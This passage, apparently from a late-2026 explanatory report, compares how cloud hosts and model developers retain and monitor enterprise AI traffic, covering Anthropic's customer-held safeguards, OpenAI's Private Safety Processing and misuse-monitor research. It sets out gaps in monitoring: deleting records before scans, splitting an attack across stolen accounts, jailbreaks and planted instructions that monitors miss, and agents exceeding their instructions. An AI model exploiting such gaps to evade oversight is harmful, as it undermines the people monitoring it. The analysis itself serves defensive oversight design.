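Some Bedrock customers objected to the June sharing requirement because they had chosen AWS to keep their prompts away from model developers. A business can agree to let AWS hold its prompts without agreeing to let Anthropic hold them.

Anthropic's reply to these customers was confusing at first. By 26 July, Anthropic was saying that data retained on Bedrock "stays in AWS", although AWS still required customers to allow sharing. A security team that read both companies' documentation had good reason to trust AWS's, which was less reassuring.

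The answer became much stronger in September, when Fable 5.1 became available on Bedrock without the sharing requirement. Customers without an exemption still can't avoid storage entirely, but those who mainly wanted to keep their content from Anthropic now have most of what they asked for on Bedrock. On Google, the statements about sharing Fable 5 traffic still contradict each other.

### Fear of a precedent

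Customers who accept storage for one model may find it harder to refuse for the next, and opponents fear that the rule will spread. Anthropic stated in June that it would apply to future models of similar or greater ability. Steven Swift of Suzu Labs, who supports retention, told Global Security Mag that he expected the same rule on all newer models and probably on older ones too. He reasoned that older models often have weaker safeguards, so the case for logging them could be just as strong.

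Anthropic responds that the rule covers only the models on its list, and it has kept to that so far. It exempted a new Opus model, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, and all six models designated by November belong to the Fable and Mythos families. However, Google now also logs all traffic from four families of OpenAI models by default.

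Anthropic predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike its policy, and that it might lose business unless competitors followed, according to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. OpenAI announced in August that eligible customers could use its frontier models with zero data retention. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer thezvi listed Fable's retention problem among several reasons Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, including unpopular Opus models and strong competition from OpenAI's Astra. It is therefore unclear how much the retention rule alone slowed growth.

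Anthropic hasn't said whether it will raise its threshold as ordinary models improve. If the threshold stays where it is, a future Opus or Sonnet model could cross it, and the rule would then apply to customers who had avoided it by staying on those models.

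## Monitoring data held by the customer

On 1 September 2026, the day Claude Fable 5.1 launched, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets businesses keep the 30-day record in their own cloud storage. Software searches the record for misuse, and the customer's staff, rather than Anthropic's, read whatever it flags.

Willing reported that Anthropic told customers EFS gave them "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)". This claim is overstated because EFS requires a stored copy that software can open, while zero data retention does not. Google similarly stores one Gemini model's logs inside the customer's environment.

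### What customers can switch on, and who pays

In September, Anthropic described three parts of EFS that customers could turn on separately: storage in their own cloud account, encryption with their own keys, and fully automated review, with no human reviewers at Anthropic. A company that uses its own storage also sets the access rules and keeps a log of who opens the data.

Anthropic didn't say whether its reviewers could still read flagged conversations if a customer moved its data but left fully automated review off. Reports on the November beta describe the ban on human review as a standard part of EFS, so customers may no longer be able to leave fully automated review off, but they should confirm this.

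Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, and using it doesn't change the model's behaviour, price or rate limits. The cloud provider bills the customer for storing, reading and writing the data, and for moving it out of the provider's network. Metz reports that Jon Turow, who leads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Bloomberg he expected the storage fees to be "immaterial" compared with what customers already pay for cloud storage.

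That is plausible for the insurer. If its claims assistant handles 10,000 requests a month at 20 kilobytes each, a month's record is about 200 megabytes. Coding agents that resend large parts of a program with every request would produce far more. Most companies will probably spend more on staff to review the alerts than on storage.

### What had shipped by December

Anthropic opened EFS to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), it was available on Amazon Bedrock, Claude on Google Cloud, and Anthropic's own Claude Platform, including the version sold through AWS. Support for Microsoft Foundry was "coming soon". Customers could store the data in Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage, but not yet in Azure Blob Storage, which Anthropic had also promised in September.

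Abdullahi's article *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* reports that Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe tried the system in private testing. Other companies can apply through Anthropic's request form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, which gives no eligibility criteria and warns that applying doesn't guarantee access.

### One alert, from request to decision

Suppose the insurer runs its claims assistant on Fable 5.2 through Bedrock with EFS, and a thief steals the assistant's access key. Each night the thief asks for help with one stage of a break-in at another company. A real-time classifier checks each request but flags none of them, so the model answers.

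The prompt and the answer then go to the insurer's S3 storage. The provider "promptly" deletes its temporary copy, according to Abdullahi, who gives no time limit. The insurer has to keep its own copy for 30 days.

Next, software scans the stored text. On Bedrock and on Google-managed Claude, the cloud provider runs Anthropic's monitoring software, and all the data stays in the provider's environment. On the Claude Platform, Anthropic presumably runs the software. Munish Kumar Sharma, Wells Fargo's security chief, described the arrangement that way: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

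In September, Anthropic didn't explain whether its own platform sends the text to Anthropic's servers for the scan. Its warning about fees for moving data out of the customer's cloud suggests that some text may be sent. A customer that needs its content to stay in one cloud has a clearer promise on Bedrock or Google-managed Claude.

Monitoring software has to decrypt text to scan it, wherever the scan runs. Encryption with the customer's own keys therefore keeps out people who lack permission, but it can't hide the text from the monitoring system. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an early September article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, made this point and noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published an independent audit of its design.

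In the summary of a conference talk, OpenAI engineer Sai Deep Tetali discusses several technical ways to support such a promise (Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*). Confidential computing runs a program in protected memory that the machine's operator can't read, and remote attestation gives the customer cryptographic proof of which program is running. Tetali lists software updates among the remaining difficulties, since each new version could handle the text differently. Anthropic didn't say in its September announcement whether EFS uses either technique.

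The timing of the scans is also unclear. Turow described "occasional 15-minute scans", which could mean that each scan takes 15 minutes or covers 15 minutes of traffic. If each scan covers only 15 minutes, the thief's requests from different nights would never appear in the same scan, and the software would have to keep data between scans to connect them. Anthropic says it analyses a "rolling window" of traffic but doesn't give its length. If the insurer deletes its records after 30 days, a longer window would be no more useful.

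If the software detects the pattern, it creates a Safety Case. This is a short report with the category of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the flagged transcripts, but no prompts or responses. The insurer's security team can fetch the report from storage or through an API, or feed it into the system that collects the team's other security alerts.

Anthropic wrote in September that flags "go directly to the customer", but Turow said in November that Anthropic also gets an alert, without access to the related data. Abdullahi calls what Anthropic receives "monitoring metadata". Neither Turow nor Abdullahi lists the fields, so it isn't clear whether Anthropic sees the customer's name, the category of harm or the number of flagged transcripts.

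An analyst at the insurer uses the ID numbers to open the transcripts. A claims assistant should not be getting questions about breaking into a network, so the analyst cancels the stolen key and reports back to Anthropic. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the reports on the beta specify what the analyst must report, how soon, or whether Anthropic could suspend the insurer based on the alert alone.

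### Why regulated companies want to do the review

Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, helped Anthropic decide who would hold the data and the keys, what the software could access, and when a person could look at the data. They objected mainly to outside reviewers, because their own staff are already cleared to read confidential material.

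In-house reviewers also know things that Anthropic doesn't. If the software flags a series of requests to attack a server, the company's security team can check whether it had scheduled a test of that server. An Anthropic reviewer would see the same requests but not the test schedule, and might have to suspend the account or ask the company anyway.

Another reason is that companies already monitor their employees for theft and sabotage, and some told Anthropic they wanted help extending this to AI agents. EFS looks for agents that exceed their instructions, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. The company that owns the database has the most to lose and can shut the agent down.

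These are good reasons for a bank to prefer EFS to storage at Anthropic, but weaker evidence that EFS catches misuse equally well. The customers' praise appeared in Anthropic's own announcement, before the beta opened, and is mostly about who holds the data. Help Net Security noted in September that the companies consulted were a self-selected group of large buyers.

### When the customer is the abuser

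A company that wants to misuse the model has little reason to report itself. The main protection is that the company can't block the alert telling Anthropic that the software found something. Real-time classifiers also continue to block requests, and Anthropic decides which organisations can join. A criminal with a new account and a stolen credit card probably wouldn't qualify, and would then have to accept the ordinary 30-day storage to use Fable.

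However, Anthropic can't check the company's explanation. If the company replies that the flagged requests were part of an authorised security test, Anthropic has only the alert to compare with that claim. If Anthropic stored its own copy of the requests, one of its reviewers could read them.

The customer also controls the storage and the encryption keys. A dishonest administrator could try to delete a conversation before the software scans it, or withdraw the software's permission to decrypt it. AWS could detect missing records without reading any text by comparing the number of requests it served with the number of records stored. Anthropic didn't mention such a check in September, and without one, the monitoring depends on the administrator's honesty.

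Misuse by an ordinary employee is an easier case because the employer usually wants to catch that person and can look up who sent the request. The employer should ensure that the people who receive the alerts can't delete the records.

### When nobody acts on the alert

An honest customer might still respond slowly. If an alert about the stolen key arrives on a Friday night and the insurer has no weekend security staff, the thief can keep using it until Monday. Turow said customers can decide how to respond, and neither Anthropic's announcement nor the reports on the beta mention a deadline or a penalty for not responding.

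False alarms make this more likely. If the insurer has 50,000 conversations a month and the software wrongly flags one in 5,000, the staff have ten false alarms to review. At one in 500, they have 100, and a real case is easier to miss. Anthropic gave no error rate when it announced EFS. It has promised not to train its classifiers on customers' data under EFS, which rules out one way of reducing the errors.

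Anthropic could follow up on an unanswered alert, since it would know from its own copy that something happened. It could presumably use its enforcement powers to suspend the account, but it would have to choose between cutting off a bank that may have done nothing wrong and leaving a possible attacker connected. Anthropic would reduce the problem by publishing a response time for each category of harm and what happens when a customer misses it.

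### When an attack crosses several customers

The third weakness is that each customer can read only its own record. Suppose the thief has stolen keys from the insurer, a law firm and a hospital, and uses each key for two stages of the break-in. The insurer's record contains two technical questions that may look harmless, and its staff have no right to see the other four.

EFS can compare traffic across a company's accounts, and a company may have many. Anthropic's September threat report described an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. If all those agents used one customer's account, EFS could in principle link their activity.

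Neither the announcement nor the reports on the beta indicate that the software compares monitoring data from different customers' stores. AWS operates the monitoring for every EFS customer on Bedrock, so it could technically run such a comparison, but banks that asked for separate custody might object. Anthropic could also compare the alerts it receives. Similar alerts from three customers on the same night would be a useful clue, but an attack spread across customers would produce them only if each customer's share were suspicious enough to trigger an alert.

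The published design is weakest against this objection, which applies to the kind of attack that Anthropic used to justify storage in June. Storage at each host has a milder version of the same problem.

### A record that others can demand

Keeping the record also creates a legal risk for the customer. In the *New York Times'* copyright lawsuit, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said this didn't affect zero-data-retention customers because it had never held their data. DeepLearning.AI pointed out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had addressed whether someone suing the AI company could obtain logs on a customer's servers.

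The customer is more obviously exposed in its own lawsuits. An insurer that keeps no log has no conversations to hand over under ZDR, but with EFS it holds 30 days of them, which a policyholder disputing a claim might request. A company that already logs its prompts has this risk under either arrangement.

### Zero retention in the meantime

Until they can move to EFS, eligible customers can use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with ZDR. Anthropic or the cloud provider contacts those that qualify, and others can ask. As of 24 November, Anthropic limited the option to customers' "own internal business applications". The insurer could use it for a tool that helps staff summarise claims files, but probably not for the claims assistant, since policyholders use that. Some software companies that build on Claude may offer the same option to their business customers under terms agreed with Anthropic.

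The exemption ends only the storage of content and the review of stored content. Anthropic's usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to all traffic, so Anthropic can block a request or act against an account. It can also change or withdraw the exemption, including in response to misuse.

AWS says the arrangement ends on 31 December 2026, which gave Bedrock customers just over five weeks from the opening of the beta to set up EFS. Anthropic says only that the arrangement is for a limited time, so it is unclear whether the same date applies on Google or Foundry. This matters most to Foundry customers, because EFS wasn't yet available to them when the beta opened.

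On Bedrock, AWS grants the exemption by letting Fable accept the retention mode "none", and would presumably remove that permission when the exemption ends. Accounts set to "none" would then probably get an error, while those set to "aws_review" would keep working and AWS would start storing their traffic again without an error to alert the customer. Companies relying on the exemption can avoid this unnoticed storage by setting their accounts to "none" before the end of the year.

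### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI had announced a similar design two weeks before Anthropic. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026), OpenAI promised to keep offering zero data retention (ZDR) to eligible API customers and previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which looks for misuse across related requests.

PSP has two versions. In one, the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. In the other, OpenAI stores it, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have. In both, automated systems examine the content. If they find a risk, the customer gets a full alert and OpenAI gets only the category and severity.

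OpenAI uses this signal to decide whether to act against the account. A customer that disagrees can check its own records and choose to send OpenAI the relevant text in an appeal. It may therefore have to reveal confidential material to show that it didn't break the rules. As with current ZDR, OpenAI still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for human review.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, said in August that OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert, while Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). Anthropic moved to much the same division with EFS. Gogia thought the design was feasible but hard for outsiders to verify, and that it shifted the work of investigating to the customer.

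OpenAI planned to start the rollout in September. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a post by the AI consultancy Convective, gives 22 September as the start date. By 23 November, OpenAI listed "ZDR with Private Safety Processing" among its data controls and required customers using it to set up their own storage.

The November rules also qualify the August promise. OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for ZDR for specific customers, after written notice. It can then apply one of two arrangements:

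| Arrangement | What OpenAI may store | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Private Retention with PSP | Content in encrypted logs on infrastructure that OpenAI manages | None, unless the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | Content that classifiers flag as a possible violation | Allowed |

OpenAI can impose Safety Retention only if it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severely risky activity. When the customer may be the abuser, this lets OpenAI staff read that customer's later requests. Anthropic can similarly withdraw the interim exemption, but in September it described no equivalent measure for a customer already on EFS.

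PSP doesn't appear to cover OpenAI models bought through Bedrock, Google or Azure. OpenAI's August promise and November rules concern its own API, and OpenAI doesn't say in either that PSP works on the three clouds. Customers there still depend on each cloud's own exemption. Even if a company has set up PSP with OpenAI directly, Google will probably log its GPT Astra traffic for up to 30 days until the company gets a separate approval.

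## What each arrangement lets the model developer see

How much OpenAI and Anthropic learn about a customer depends on which cloud sells the model and whether the customer has an exemption. The table compares the arrangements under AWS's rules of October and November 2026, Google's of 23 and 29 November, Microsoft's of 1 May, and Anthropic's from October to early December. It leaves out the separate rules for apparent child abuse images.

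| Model and arrangement | Content stored | Who may read it | Who grants the exemption | What reaches the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 on Bedrock | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | AWS's rule mentions only software | – | No content |
| The same, with ZDR | None | Nobody | AWS, in coordination with OpenAI | No content |
| Claude Fable on Bedrock | All traffic, up to 30 days | AWS staff, if flagged | – | No content |
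| The same, with interim ZDR | None | Nobody | Anthropic, which manages eligibility | No content |
| Claude Fable on Bedrock or Google, with EFS | All traffic for 30 days, in the customer's storage | The customer's staff | Anthropic | An alert without content |
| GPT Astra on Google | All traffic, up to 30 days | Google staff, if flagged | – | Developer's tools may analyse the logs |
| The same, with ZDR | None | Nobody | OpenAI | The customer's request for ZDR |
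| Claude Fable on Google | All traffic, up to 30 days | Google staff, if flagged | – | Google and Anthropic give conflicting accounts |
| The same, with ZDR | None | Nobody | Anthropic | No stored content |
| Azure OpenAI | Apparently a sample, probably up to 30 days | Microsoft staff | – | No content |
| The same, with modified abuse monitoring | None for abuse monitoring | Nobody | Microsoft | No content |
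| Claude Opus 5.5 on Foundry, hosted on Azure | Flagged content, up to 2 years; unclear for the rest | Anthropic's reviewers | – | All content, because Anthropic runs the model |
| The same, with ZDR | Flagged content, up to 2 years | Anthropic's reviewers | Anthropic | All content during processing |
| Claude Fable on Foundry | All traffic for 30 days; flagged content up to 2 years | Anthropic's reviewers, if flagged | – | All content |
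| The same, with interim ZDR | None, except possibly flagged content | Anthropic's reviewers, if it keeps any | Anthropic | All content during processing |

A model developer can learn something about a customer without ever receiving a prompt. The host might share classifier flags, totals or the customer's name, ask the developer to approve the customer, or report that it has suspended one. In the next table, "yes" or "no" means that a company has published a statement saying so.

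| What the developer might have | Bedrock | Google Cloud | Azure OpenAI | Claude on Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | No | Tools may analyse logs; conflicting accounts for Claude | No | Yes |
| Flags or metrics | Not stated, apart from EFS alerts | Not stated, apart from EFS alerts | Not stated | Yes |
| The customer's identity | Not stated for ordinary use | In part | Not stated | Yes |
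| Power to approve or refuse | Yes, for some uses and exemptions | Yes, for ZDR | No role published | Yes |
| Notice of enforcement | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Anthropic enforces its own rules |

### Content

On 17 October, AWS described Bedrock's security model as "zero operator access", with exceptions for particular models and for child abuse material. Those exceptions let AWS store and sometimes review content, but they don't give Anthropic or OpenAI access to it.

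Google's position is less clear, because Google Cloud lets developers' tools analyse Advanced AI logs without describing what the tools send back. OpenAI's tool might return only a score or also the prompt. Google states that its own employees may assess flagged prompts, and it gives developers' employees no such role. But the contract's safety addendum of 30 July allows review by "authorized personnel" with a need to know, without specifying whose personnel they are.

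### Flags and aggregate metrics

By 17 October, AWS had removed its June statement about sharing classifier metrics with model developers. Neither AWS's rules nor Microsoft's specify whether developers get such metrics now.

The developer's options depend on how detailed these figures are. If OpenAI learned that malware flags on its models had doubled in a week, it could look for a new weakness in its safeguards, but it couldn't identify the people responsible. A score for each account would let it ask the host about a specific customer.

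On Foundry, Anthropic has the more detailed kind of information because it holds the scores and identifiers itself. It could notice, without opening any conversation, that one account triggers its cyber classifier every night.

### The customer's identity

Microsoft gives Anthropic the contact details of customers who buy Claude on Foundry so that Anthropic can get in touch with them about the model, according to an April copy of Microsoft's privacy rules.

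Google collects similar information about Claude customers. According to Google Cloud's instructions for Fable 5, a customer on Google's online terms must answer questions about its company and intended use and accept Anthropic's terms to enable the model. The instructions don't specify whether Anthropic gets the answers. A reply in the Google forum thread *Privacy, Vertex and Claude 3* says that Claude 3 customers submitted a form with their Google account and project ID and that Google passed details from it to Anthropic for approval, but this is weak evidence about the process in 2026.

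OpenAI probably learns which Google customers ask for zero data retention (ZDR), because Google's account team sends their requests to OpenAI. AWS's retention and abuse-detection rules don't mention giving developers the names of ordinary Bedrock customers, and Microsoft's rules don't mention giving customers' names to OpenAI.

In all of these cases, the developer would learn the name of the business that holds the cloud account, not the name of the end user.

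### The power to approve or refuse

Developers on Bedrock decide who gets ZDR and also set policies on how customers may use their models. AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock*, a June 2026 post for public-sector customers, explains that these policies may restrict law enforcement, surveillance and facial recognition, among other uses. Some restrictions are absolute, but a customer can ask the developer to lift others. A police force that wants an exception would presumably have to describe its plans, so the developer may know quite a lot about the force before receiving any of its prompts.

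This way, the developer learns what the customer intends to do, which may differ from what the customer later does. On Google, when OpenAI approves ZDR, it also ends the storage that could have revealed a difference, so OpenAI has to judge the customer largely on its application.

On Azure, OpenAI has no published part in the exemption, which Microsoft handles itself.

### Notice of enforcement

AWS, Google and Microsoft contact the customer when they suspect abuse. None of them states in its monitoring rules that it also tells the model developer, even though AWS and Google check for breaches of developers' terms as well as their own. AWS could therefore suspend a customer for breaking Anthropic's rules while Anthropic, unaware of the suspension, continued to serve the same company directly.

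Anthropic itself monitors Claude on Foundry, so it doesn't need a report from Microsoft. It is unclear whether Anthropic would warn Microsoft about a customer that also uses Azure OpenAI.

### One actor with three accounts

Suppose a person working on a break-in has access to three accounts. The first uses Claude Fable 5.1 on Bedrock without an exemption, the second uses GPT Astra on Google Cloud with default logging, and the third uses Azure OpenAI with modified abuse monitoring. The person sends ten requests through each account in the same week, and the classifiers flag two from each account.

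AWS stores all ten Fable requests and the model's answers for up to 30 days. Its software can compare them, and its staff may read the two that the classifier flagged. Anthropic doesn't receive the text.

Google also stores all ten exchanges for up to 30 days. Google's software, and possibly OpenAI's, can compare them. Google's employees may assess the two flagged prompts.

Microsoft does not store any of the text for abuse monitoring. Its automated review can still examine each request as it arrives and treat the two flags as part of a pattern. If Microsoft later asks the account holder about the flags, it won't have a copy of the requests.

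At the end of the week, the hosts' abuse logs hold 20 of the 30 requests, ten at AWS and ten at Google. Staff at the two companies may read four of them. OpenAI trained two of the three models, but its tools can examine at most the ten requests on Google. Anthropic trained the other model and has none of the text.

No documentation describes anyone in this chain comparing the three accounts. Each host probably has billing details and network addresses for its own account, and the same payment card or address in all three would be a strong clue. But no host could notice the match without the others' records. Storing requests for longer would not help, because each host would still have only its own customers' requests.

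The account holder might do better if one company owns all three accounts and keeps its own logs, because its security team could line up the requests by time and employee. But it would need to record the Google traffic in its own application, because Google's customer-side logging supported Gemini and Claude in July 2026, and Google Cloud did not list OpenAI's models. If the accounts belong to three companies and the person has stolen a key from each, each company has only the evidence from its own account.

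After the break-in, the police could try to assemble the rest by demanding records from each host. They would have to make those demands within 30 days to get all the text from AWS and Google. Microsoft could supply account records and perhaps its automated findings.

### Ways for a host to tell a developer

Google has documented the most direct route, in which it can send prompts and responses for certain Advanced AI models to the developer's trust and safety team in real time. In July, Google Cloud described this sharing as "tamper-proof". To turn it on, a customer accepts the safety addendum and then names Anthropic in the model's settings. The customer has to do this for each location where it uses the model. Google blocks sharing by default for projects inside its VPC Service Controls, a security boundary meant to stop data from leaving, so customers with such projects have to file a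 support request to allow it.

If Google still sends logs to Anthropic, Anthropic could compare Claude traffic from Google with traffic from its own platform and Foundry. This wouldn't solve the three-account case, because Google sends a log only to the company that made the model, and in July Anthropic was the only developer it listed. Anthropic's October statement that retained data stays in Google Cloud casts doubt on whether Google still sends logs at all.

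The contract's July addendum lets Google aggregate customers' data for safety purposes, which could help Google connect accounts on its own cloud. But the addendum ties that purpose to the safe use of Advanced AI in the customer's project, and it doesn't mention giving data to developers or other hosts.

Google has also become better at telling users apart within one account. Since 11 November, a business that serves many users has been able to attach an anonymised ID for each user to its requests, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). Google can then act against one user instead of suspending the whole project. The feature covers Gemini and Google's video model Veo, so it wouldn't help with GPT Astra. Each business invents its own IDs, so the same person would normally have a different one at every company.

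On Foundry, Microsoft and Anthropic can each find the same request in their own systems, because every response carries two request IDs. Anthropic asks customers to include both when they report a problem. The companies provide the IDs for technical support but could also use them to investigate abuse of Claude. The IDs don't link Claude requests to OpenAI requests.

Outside the contracts, hosts and developers are most likely to share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In March 2025 it announced that its members, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying model capabilities. Every host and developer in the example was a member. The announcement didn't commit members to exchange customers' names or flagged prompts, so the agreement seems better suited to warning others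 about a new technique than to tracing one person.

Hosts and developers can cooperate on weaknesses in the models themselves without identifying a customer, as when AWS's testers helped Anthropic strengthen Fable 5's safeguards in June. For child abuse images, AWS can report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which can connect the reports it receives from many companies. No comparable centre appears in the three clouds' rules for cyber or biological misuse.

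### What the EU's code asks of developers

Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and makes the company that provides the model responsible for monitoring. OpenAI therefore has this duty for GPT Astra, whichever cloud the customer uses.

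Measure 3.5 requires the developer to keep gathering information about the model's abilities and effects after release. The code suggests methods such as user feedback, incident reporting channels, rewards for finding flaws, searches of public forums and known malware, privacy-preserving analysis of logs, and collecting information about breaches of the model's use restrictions. The developer has to consider these methods but can choose among them. If it also sells products built on the model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, it has to monitor the model in those products too.

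The code has no separate measure for a model that another company hosts. OpenAI must still monitor its model when Microsoft runs a copy, but the code doesn't require it to obtain Azure customers' prompts. OpenAI could learn a good deal from ChatGPT and its own API, and ask Microsoft for totals from Azure. The EU's AI Office, which oversees these duties, would have to judge whether that is enough for a model used heavily through other companies' clouds.

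Developers must also report serious incidents to the AI Office. For a serious cybersecurity breach, the first report is due within five days of the developer learning that its model was involved. The code asks developers to make it easier for other companies and users to report incidents to them, for example by publicising which channels to use.

In the three-account case, this may achieve little. AWS, Google and Microsoft could each warn or suspend the account it sees without telling OpenAI or Anthropic. The five days begin only when the developer becomes aware of the break-in, so a developer that never hears about it has no deadline. The three cloud companies have duties under the code for models they provide themselves, but hosting someone else's model doesn't by itself give them the developer's duty to report.

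### What an outsider can check

Customers can check several of these settings themselves. On Google, they can query a Claude model's configuration, and the response includes "ANTHROPIC" if sharing is on. On Bedrock, they can see whether the model accepts the mode "none". On Azure, they can look for the ContentLogging entry.

All of these checks rely on the host's own reporting. They can confirm that Microsoft has recorded an exemption, but they can't rule out that a copy of a prompt exists elsewhere or that OpenAI receives metrics. Google's Access Transparency records show when Google's staff open content, but Google doesn't specify whether a scan by a developer's tool would appear in them.

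According to a May 2026 answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, no single document described all aspects of data retention for Claude on Foundry. Anthropic has published more since then, but customers still have to combine its hosting guide with its retention guide.

None of the three cloud providers cites an independent audit of abuse monitoring in the rules compared here. Microsoft refers customers to Azure's general compliance certifications. The audits behind these usually test relevant controls such as encryption and staff access, but a certificate doesn't show whether reviewers opened only the prompts the rules allow.

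Anthropic's assurances also come from the company itself. In October it stated that it regularly tests its security programme, but it didn't name an outside tester or publish results. The white paper mentioned in its July policy was on its own Trust Center. DeepLearning.AI noted that by early September neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had published an independent audit of its design for customer-held data. The companies may show confidential audit reports to large customers, so the lack of a published audit doesn't prove that none has been done.

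A useful audit would send test prompts through exempt accounts and then search the host's storage for them. It would compare the log of what reviewers opened with what the classifiers had flagged. It would also list every field the host sends to the developer, which would show whether AWS has stopped sharing classifier metrics or has only removed the sentence about them.

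## Whether misuse can be detected without stored traffic

Real-time classifiers can catch some misuse without storing anything, so they can keep running under zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic and the customers who objected to its retention rule agree on this, but they disagree about the misuse that classifiers miss. Anthropic argues that finding it requires keeping the prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days. A company that insists on ZDR is relying on real-time checks and ordinary account records to be enough.

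Who is right depends on how many requests the software has to compare.

| What the software compares | Example | What someone has to keep |
|---|---|---|
| The parts of one request, including any earlier messages sent with it | A direct request for malware | Nothing once the model has answered |
| One account's requests over days or weeks | A break-in planned over several nights | Some record of the earlier requests |
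| Requests from several accounts or clouds | The same break-in divided among three stolen keys | Records that one company can bring together |

Chat software usually resends the earlier messages with each new question, so a classifier can read a 40-message conversation even if the host has stored none of it. The host loses that context only when the user starts a new conversation or changes accounts.

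To detect misuse that spans conversations, a provider could store the full text, a few selected prompts, or only scores and times. Recent research gives some idea of how much each adds to detection.

### Classifiers that check one exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to check each answer together with the conversation that led to it. A small detector called a linear probe uses numbers the model has already computed while writing its answer, so the check takes very little extra compute. If the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, the system sends it to a second stage, which combines the probe's score with that of a separate language model trained to recognise harmful content.

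When Anthropic ran the system on real customer traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or one in 2,000. The previous version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai, or about 19 more refusals. If the insurer with the claims assistant has 50,000 single-question conversations a month, at those rates the new system would interrupt about 25 of them and the old one about 190.

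Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to get the new system to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None found a single technique that produced answers to all eight as detailed as an unprotected model's.

An earlier experiment shows why the classifier needs to check the prompt and the answer together. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts, or one per 53,000, against a system that checked the two separately. Against a classifier that checked them together, they found two in 226,000, or one per 113,000. The second rate is imprecise because it is based on only two findings, but a lower rate is plausible because an answer can look harmless without the question.

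None of this requires the host to store content. The probe needs access to the model's internal calculations, so the company that runs the model would also have to run the probe. On Bedrock that would be AWS, which could use a probe supplied by Anthropic without sending Anthropic any text.

Anthropic trained and tested the classifiers only on questions about weapons, where one detailed answer can do great harm. The results don't show how well a similar system would detect a thief who asks for help with one stage of a break-in each night. The 0.05% figure measures how often the system flags traffic, so it doesn't show how much misuse the system misses. Anthropic ran the tests itself, and Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that expert testers outside the main programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, with considerable effort and automated tools.

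### What the rest of the conversation adds

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi measured how much a monitor gains from reading earlier messages. They built about 6,200 artificial conversations between a user, an AI agent and the agent's tools. In the harmful ones, someone either spreads a forbidden task over several ordinary-looking requests or plants instructions in material the agent reads.

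The main test of split tasks used 1,165 conversations, half of them harmful. Each monitor could wrongly flag up to 10% of the harmless conversations. A monitor that read only the agent's latest message caught 78% of the harmful conversations, while one that read the whole conversation caught 96%.

This is good evidence that monitors need context, but not that hosts need to store it. All the messages in each test belonged to one conversation, and an application that resends the conversation gives the host that context with every request. A host could therefore get most of the benefit of context under ZDR.

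The monitors also tended to flag split tasks early. Pramod and colleagues marked the stretch between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task, typically about ten messages. The best monitor raised its first flag within that stretch in only half of the harmful conversations. Most of the other flags came earlier, often over preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early flag gives the host time to intervene, but it is based on less evidence. One of the 21 early flags that the researchers examined came before the conversation contained anything harmful.

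Refusals caused a similar problem. On most of the models tested, monitors that rated the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. A host may want to know that someone attempted misuse, but its reviewers would spend much of their time on requests that the model had already refused.

The monitor that caught 96% of split tasks was no better than guessing when the harmful instruction came from outside the conversation. A version that rated the agent's actions instead of the content of the messages did well on both threats. Giving a monitor more text therefore doesn't help much if it rates the wrong thing.

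The allowance of 10% for mistakes is far too generous for a real service. The share of flags that turn out to be correct is:

correct share = (catch rate × harmful share) / (catch rate × harmful share + false-positive rate × harmless share)

If one in 10,000 of the insurer's 50,000 monthly conversations were harmful, the monitor would catch nearly all five and wrongly flag about 5,000 others. Only about one flag in 1,000 would be correct. The researchers caution against treating their scores as proof that these monitors are ready for real traffic.

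A host could use such a monitor to choose conversations for a slower, more accurate check. The host might need to keep the text until that check finished, but this would justify storage for minutes or hours rather than 30 days.

The data has weaknesses too. One AI model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated all the tools, so real conversations may be harder or easier to judge. Other AI models marked where the harm began in split tasks, and two of them chose the same message in 67.5% of the 40 conversations they both marked.

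### One user over several conversations

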